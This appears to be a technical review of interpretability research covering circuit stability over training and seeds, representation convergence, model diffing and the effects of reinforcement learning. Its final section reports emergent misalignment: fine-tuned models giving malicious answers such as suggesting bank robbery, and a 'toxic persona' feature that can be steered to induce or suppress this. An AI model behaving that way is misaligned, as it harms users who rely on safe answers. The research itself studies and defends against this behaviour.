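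To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues used the steps that Wang's team had found in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads pass this on, and name movers copy the other name. At each checkpoint they identified the heads that currently fitted each role, then calculated

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads in this role}}{\text{effect of ablating all heads that could feed the next step}}$$

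In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. The shares didn't shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist when the heads that carry it out change, but it comes from only one task. The measure also covers only the steps that researchers already knew, and with a share of 50%, other routes could appear and disappear unnoticed. The circuits did differ in their details. Pythia-160M had no duplicate token heads, while the larger models did. The heads that lower the logit of a repeated name helped Pythia, whereas their equivalents in GPT-2 small, the negative name movers, worked against the right answer. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

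Circuits in larger models kept more of the same components from one checkpoint to the next, as measured by Jaccard similarity. This is the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 20 components with 15 in common have a similarity of 15/25, or 0.6. However, the circuit for gendered pronouns sometimes changed considerably late in training.

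### Ten runs of the same model

All of these results come from one training run per size. The PolyPythias suite has ten runs at each of five sizes, which lets researchers measure how much training outcomes vary with the random seed. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy was nearly the same across seeds, apart from the two outliers at 410 million parameters. Probes for seven linguistic properties, such as part of speech and sentiment, also improved on similar schedules across seeds.

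The runs agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ, which corrects the observed rate of agreement $p_o$ for the rate expected by chance $p_e$:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If a test has four options and the models choose each equally often, $p_e$ is 0.25, so two runs would give the same answer to only about 62.5% of the questions. κ had been higher around step 1,000, at about 0.7, when the models had just begun to do better than chance. The researchers suspect that at that stage all the runs were choosing the same wrong answers by default.

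Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar rise and fall in the models' next-token probabilities. They calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between five of the PolyPythias seeds at each size:

| Steps | Differences between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Almost constant | Giving every token nearly the same probability |
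| 16–256 | Shrink sharply | Learning overall token frequencies |
| 256–2,000 | Grow sharply | Starting to use context |
| After 2,000 | Shrink slowly, mainly in larger models | Improving their use of context |

The loss fell throughout, so the runs improved while growing less alike. This can happen because runs that give the correct word the same probability can still divide the rest differently among the wrong words. Suppose the correct word is "are", and two runs both start with probabilities of 0.1 for "are", 0.3 for "is" and 0.6 for "of". Later, both give "are" 0.5, but one gives "is" 0.4 and "of" 0.1, while the other gives "is" 0.1 and "of" 0.4. Each run's loss falls from 2.30 to 0.69, while the divergence between them rises from 0 to 0.42.

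The smallest models trained from different seeds never became similar to each other again. Models from different seeds also differed more on rare words than on common ones, and more on nouns and verbs than on words such as "the". An interpretability result about common grammatical words may therefore replicate across seeds more easily than one about rare names.

Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, because the differences between models trained with different random seeds begin to shrink at about the time in-context learning improves. This evidence is based only on timing, and the learning rate also stops rising at about that point, around step 2,000.

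The two outlier runs differed from the rest in their weights as well as their accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint with statistics such as the size and variance of its weights, and fitted a statistical model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. The eight normal runs passed through the states in order. The outliers entered the third state early, never made the normal move to the fourth, and later fell back to an earlier one. These signs preceded the drop in accuracy. But predicting a run's final accuracy from its states required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the method can't yet give early warning. The close fit ($R^2$ = 0.99) is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the regression used only ten runs and the two outliers supplied most of the variation.

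Fine-grained structure can vary even between successful training runs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped the internal structure of four runs of the small model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. The overall layout was very similar across runs, but one part of the map, which the paper calls the spacing fin, developed one way in two runs and another way in the other two.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

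Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons with a counterpart in every run. They took five GPT-2 models that differed in their random seed, ran them on 100 million tokens, and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the others. Among tens of thousands of candidates, some will match fairly well by chance. They therefore subtracted the best correlation that remained after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer:

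$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho^{m}_{ij}-\max_j \bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $\rho^m_{ij}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ of model $m$, $\bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}$ is the same correlation after mixing, and $M$ is the set of four other models. A neuron counted as universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5, as it was for 1.23% of neurons in GPT-2 medium, 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

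Most universal neurons had a clear meaning. Some responded to a particular letter, some to a comma just before the current token, and others to medical text. They were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each detect one specific thing. Their counterparts in other models tended to be at similar depths. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models and found that over 80% were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them raised the loss significantly.

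The seeds may have more in common than the low percentages suggest, because the test requires a one-to-one match and misses features that one network represents with a single neuron and another with several. If a neuron's activation is the sum of two independent parts of equal variance, and another model has a separate neuron for each part, the best correlation is $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71. With a chance baseline of 0.25, the excess is 0.46, which is below the threshold. The threshold is also arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Sparse autoencoders don't resolve the question, because their dictionaries vary with their own random seeds even when the model stays the same.

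### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that models become more alike as they improve, even if they differ in architecture and training data, and that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger models are better able to find the ones that work for many, and that training favours simple solutions.

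They tested this by comparing language models with image models on photographs from Wikipedia and their captions. The vectors from two such models have unrelated coordinates, so they compared which inputs each model places close together. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap finds the $k$ photographs nearest to each photograph in the image model and the $k$ captions nearest to its caption in the language model, and counts how many belong to the same pairs:

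$$\text{overlap}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Better language models had more overlap with image models, but the score only reached 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. With 1,024 pairs and $k$ = 10, as in a later replication, chance would give about 0.01. The score is far above that, but the two models still share fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Some mismatch is unavoidable because a caption leaves out much of what is in a photograph. More detailed captions did increase the overlap.

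The other common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities at once. If $\bar K_A$ is the table of dot products between every pair of inputs in model A, after centring, then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle \bar K_A,\bar K_B\rangle}{\lVert\bar K_A\rVert\,\lVert\bar K_B\rVert}$$

which works like a correlation between the two tables. Rotating a model's activations changes neither measure. The two checkpoints in the toy model at the start of this section have a CKA of 1, although they use different heads and perpendicular directions. Convergence in this sense therefore doesn't imply that two models share components or directions, and it doesn't test whether they use the same algorithm.

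### Do the similarities survive better tests?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more alike for uninteresting reasons. CKA between unrelated representations rises with the number of dimensions. Studies also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, they shuffled the captions many times, recalculated the best score each time, and took a high percentile of the results as the threshold $\tau$:

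$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52. Both have a corrected score of 0.17, so the apparent convergence disappears. Across 204 pairs of language and image models, the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

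In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the convergence isn't only local. They connected all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length, and found that the trees of different models also overlap more as models grow. The trend weakened when they required the shared links to have similar lengths too.

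Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute both conclusions in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Every spanning tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these made up about 88% of the links the trees shared, so tree overlap mostly repeats the local measure. They also think the correction for CKA can remove a real trend, because the threshold for the best of many layers rises with the effective number of dimensions. For the original LLaMA models, the correction turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a strongly negative one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best pair, the trend stayed positive. They consider it still open whether models converge globally.

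Koepke and others found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger test sets. Part of the reason is that comparing a fixed number of neighbours, $k$, becomes a stricter test as the set grows. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the nearest 0.01% of 100,000. When Shi and colleagues increased $k$ in proportion to the set, the overlap stayed nearly stable in several of their tests. The models therefore seem to share broad groups of similar inputs more than the very closest matches.

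*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) provides separate evidence against relying on CKA. It compared languages within each of 21 models. CKA had no association with how well skills learned in English transferred to other languages, whereas a neighbour-based measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer. One likely reason is that in many models, activations point in nearly the same direction, which makes them all look similar.

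*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures across models don't show that the models represent reality, since they might have learned the same spurious correlation. This is a serious possibility for language models because they train on much of the same web text.

### Forking a training run

Comparing finished runs can show that they differ, but not when the difference became fixed. PolyPythias can't show this either, because each run has its own starting weights and its own batches from the first step. Forking a run tests this more directly. Researchers copy a model at step $t$, train the copies on different batches, and compare the results. They repeat this for several values of $t$.

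For example, someone could train five copies of Pythia-160M onward from step 1,000 and five from step 2,000, then identify the main name mover head in each. If this head differs among the copies from step 1,000 but is the same in all the copies from step 2,000, it became fixed between those steps. The experiment could also show that the algorithm becomes fixed before the head does.

Linear mode connectivity tests whether two copies have ended up in the same region of the loss. The researchers average the two sets of weights in varying proportions and look for a rise in the loss along the way:

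$$B=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\alpha L(\theta_1)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\Big]$$

If $B$ is close to zero, the copies are linearly connected. In a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the loss $(1-ab)^2$, copies forked early might end at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both have zero loss, but the point halfway between them is (0, 0), where the loss is 1. Copies forked after the signs of the weights have settled might end at (1, 1) and (1.25, 0.8), and the loss halfway between them is only about 0.0002. The earliest fork with no barrier marks when the region became fixed.

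A barrier doesn't prove that the copies work differently. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same product, but their average, (0, 0), does not. Similarly, swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves every output of a network unchanged but can create a barrier. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks with the same architecture often reach the same region from different starting weights, once researchers reorder the neurons to match. The absence of a barrier can also mislead. The learning rate is low late in training, so the copies may stay close simply because neither can move far. To find out when a particular mechanism formed, researchers should compare the mechanism itself in each copy and use the barrier as supporting evidence.

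### Extending a claim beyond one checkpoint

A claim about what a particular head or direction does should name the model and checkpoint. Head 6 in layer 4 of Pythia-160M moved names at 10 billion training tokens but no longer did so at 40 billion. Anyone who uses such a head or a probe to monitor a model needs to test it again after further training. If the test fails, another head may now perform the same function, so the next step is to search the other heads before concluding that the mechanism has gone.

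Claims about algorithms seem to carry over better, but they are also harder to refute, because a vague enough description fits almost any circuit. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. For indirect object identification, a researcher could predict that heads which copy names will account for at least 70% of the effect at the last step. They could then test this on later checkpoints, other model sizes and, for models small enough to be in PolyPythias, other seeds.

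## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change inside a model

Most of the findings so far concern what models learn in pretraining, but developers usually train a model further before they release it. They fine-tune it on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of continuing the text. Many also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These stages typically take far less computation than pretraining but can change a model's behaviour considerably. They could build new mechanisms or change when the model uses the ones it already has.

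Suppose a model learns during RL to check its arithmetic. If RL changed only when the model checks, the base model should already have an activation direction that triggers checking, and adding it to the activations at the right moments should raise accuracy. If RL built a new mechanism, no direction in the base model should have this effect. The result could also be mixed, with the direction already present in the base model but RL teaching the later layers to respond to it by checking.

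### Features of a chat model

Model diffing is the comparison of a model's internals before and after tuning. Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with its chat version by training crosscoders on the middle layer of both. They scored each feature by the lengths of its two decoder vectors:

$$\Delta=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

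A feature scores 0.5 if its vectors for the base and chat models are equally long, and 1 if it has no vector for the base model. The researchers called features that scored above 0.9 chat-only. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 of these, but most were also present in the base model.

One cause is the shrinkage described earlier, where the penalty reduces a weak base vector to zero. The other is that the crosscoder can split a shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. If both models represent a concept at strength 1 along vectors of length 1, a single shared feature has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The two separate features also have a total penalty of 2 and rebuild the activations equally well, so the loss does not favour the shared feature, even though it is the accurate description. A crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of active features discourages the split, because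 the split uses two of them where one would be enough.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of a feature's chat vector best fits each model's activations:

$$\beta^{m}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_x\lVert\beta f(x)\,d^{\text{chat}}-h^{m}(x)\rVert^2,\qquad \nu=\frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio ν near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both models. Calculating ν separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed distinguishes splitting from shrinkage. With the second type of crosscoder, most chat-only features had a low ν for both parts.

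Some of these features respond to requests for harmful instructions, and others to false statements by the user. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation is 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?"

The researchers also added the features' chat vectors to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Near the start of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the other half closed 6%. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone closed at least as much of the gap as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. Much of what chat tuning changes therefore seems to depend on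 these few positions. But over full replies, the crosscoder's errors contained at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did.

These results don't settle whether chat tuning builds new mechanisms, because a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that the model now uses in other situations. A feature can also look new if its direction only drifts during tuning, as Barez and colleagues warn. Some of the standard crosscoder's mistakes suggest reuse. It had 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with nearly the same direction, and in about 60% of these pairs the two features were mostly active on different text, so the two models appear to represent those concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

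### Steering a base model through a maths problem

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce these models' abilities by steering the base models they came from. They studied nine pairs, each made up of a reasoning model and its base model. Four of the reasoning models, the Open-Reasoner-Zero series, came from RL on a base model. Four others were distilled, meaning their developers fine-tuned a base model on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

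The researchers first used a very small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token. They then combined the two models into a hybrid. The base model writes the text, and wherever the two models disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activations select a category, whose vector steers the base model. The measure of success is

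$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{hybrid accuracy}-\text{base accuracy}}{\text{reasoning model's accuracy}-\text{base accuracy}}$$

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the RL-trained model 97.2%, so the hybrid closed about 94% of the gap between the other two.

| Reasoning model | Recovery on GSM8K | On MATH500 | On other MATH problems |
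|---|---|---|---|
| RL, 0.5B | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| RL, 1.5B | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| RL, 7B | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| RL, 32B | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | 29% | 14% | 16% |

Recovery averaged 76% for the RL-trained models. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for distillation, which matches their results only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled models average about 8%, and recovery was almost zero for the two smallest. The last three rows of the table are the fairest comparison because those models started from the same base model.

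The choice of vector matters. In tests on two of the RL pairs, choosing categories at random reduced recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and steering with random vectors made the base model perform worse than no steering. In the RL pairs, the researchers steered only about 5–12% of tokens.

But the hybrid uses the finished reasoning model at every token, so the base model isn't reasoning alone. The researchers also fitted the vectors to the reasoning model's output, and a vector found this way might force a behaviour that the base model would never produce by itself. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that adding the vectors at a few well-chosen points is enough to get much of the improvement from the base model's existing weights.

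Venhoff and colleagues infer from the low recovery after distillation that distillation teaches the model new mechanisms. This is plausible, since distillation trains the model to imitate text it might never have generated itself, whereas RL rewards outputs it already sometimes generates. They acknowledge that recovery could also be low because their method failed to find suitable vectors.

### Before the word "wait"

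Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for the features that cause this in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained a crosscoder on this model and its base model, estimated how much each of 32,768 features raised or lowered the probability of "wait", and kept the 50 strongest in each direction.

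Features that made "wait" more likely mostly accompanied backtracking and checking. Features that made it less likely were more varied. Steering with some of them made the model start again from an earlier step, and steering with others made it express uncertainty. More of the features that suppressed "wait" seemed specific to the reasoning model. However, this crosscoder used the penalty that makes shared features look new, and the researchers advise caution about that classification.

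More reconsideration didn't reliably improve the answers. On 100 maths problems, steering with each of four features lengthened the typical solution by 21–45%. Accuracy was 81% without steering. It stayed between 79% and 84% with three of the features and fell to 61% with the fourth.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) used a base model's activations to compute a direction for backtracking. Adding this direction to the reasoning model fine-tuned from that base model caused backtracking about as reliably as adding a direction computed from the reasoning model itself. Neither direction caused backtracking when added to the base model. So the direction existed before reasoning training, but something downstream had to change before it could trigger backtracking. The direction may represent something more general, such as doubt, that the base model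 uses differently.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten released models before and after RL, a term the paper also applies to methods that train on fixed sets of preferred answers. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. The weights that RL changed were spread through nearly all layers.

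When the researchers repeated two of the training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same models, with average test scores 1.6 and 2.4 points higher. They think RL changes few weights mainly because it trains on text close to what the model already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own selected answers also changed few weights.

The share of weights that appear unchanged depends partly on the number format. These models store weights in 16 bits, and around 0.02 the available values are about 0.00012 apart, so a smaller change can be lost to rounding. This may also help explain why two runs with different seeds changed many of the same weights (about 61% overlap, compared with 37% expected by chance), since the available values are closer together for small weights, and small changes to them are less likely to be rounded away.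 The contrast with supervised fine-tuning still suggests that RL makes smaller changes.

Small weight changes are consistent with the idea that RL mostly adjusts existing mechanisms, but they don't establish it. One 7-billion-parameter model in the study kept 77% of its weights unchanged, so about 1.6 billion changed. That is far more than the total number of weights in GPT-2 small, which contains the indirect-object circuit and many other mechanisms.

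### The case for new abilities

Even for RL, the steering experiments leave much of the improvement unexplained. At 7 and 32 billion parameters, the hybrids recovered only about half of it on the harder maths problems. The rest could come from new mechanisms, or from timing too complex for 15 categories to capture.

Behavioural evidence is similarly ambiguous. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and others argued that prolonged RL expands the range of problems a model can reason about. If a tuned model often solves a problem that the base model never solves in thousands of attempts, training may have added an ability, or it may only have made the model better at choosing which steps to take. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct choices of what to do next. A base model that makes each choice correctly half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts. A tuned model that does so 95% of the time succeeds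 in 36% of attempts, even if it carries out every step exactly as before.

The evidence for reuse is therefore strongest for small RL-trained models on school mathematics. For distilled models, the low recovery and the need for many changed weights suggest new or substantially altered mechanisms.

### Checkpoints taken during reinforcement learning

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trains one sparse autoencoder on pooled activations from the base model and successive RL checkpoints, then keeps that dictionary fixed. A given feature therefore has the same direction at step 0 and step 600, and researchers can follow its activation through training. This could show whether an old feature became active in new situations before any new one formed, which can't be determined by comparing only the first and last models.

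The fixed dictionary makes changes in feature use easy to see, but if a feature's direction rotates during training, the change may look like one feature fading and another appearing. A crosscoder avoids this by giving each feature a separate direction at each checkpoint. The study also takes activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so it can't show when the model starts a check or backtracks partway through a solution.

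Other studies apply crosscoders to finished models. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares a base model with versions tuned by RL and by supervised fine-tuning. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) attributes a model's use of external tools after RL to one feature. The crosscoder it uses reserves part of its dictionary for each model. A feature in the RL-tuned model's part is exclusive to that model by design, so its placement is not evidence that the base model lacked the concept.

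### Personas and the broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. In 2025 Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on incorrect car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank.

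To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the model with each one and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the answers coherent.

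The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Several other features were active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The increase in this feature's activation also separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from the aligned ones.

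Fine-tuning a model on bad advice can make it behave badly in other situations too. A proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches the model to imitate many kinds of character, and strengthening one who gives bad advice lowers the loss on all the fine-tuning examples at once. The model would then act like that character in other situations. Reinforcement learning results support this explanation. OpenAI's o3-mini became broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded wrong answers, even though a single score per answer contains much less information than a written example. Training may need so little information because the model already represents such characters.

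The method is biased towards this explanation, because a dictionary trained on pretraining data is unlikely to contain a feature that fine-tuning created. The steering result is better evidence, since the direction already worked in the original model, whereas the backtracking direction did not work in the base model. But a single feature doesn't explain everything. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, which steering with other features could do.

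The feature can also give early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score did not rise until 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code.

A small amount of further training reversed the shift toward misalignment. After 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, the insecure-code model's misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. (That makes 140 examples, although the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another.) The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and some other bad behaviours hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 steps. Training on an unrelated subject seems to suppress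 the persona more than it suppresses the habit of writing insecure code, which first strengthened the persona.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with individual features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. A search of a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for the features' likely sources found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the features originate in pretraining, but confirming it would require training a model without such stories and checking whether the features still form.
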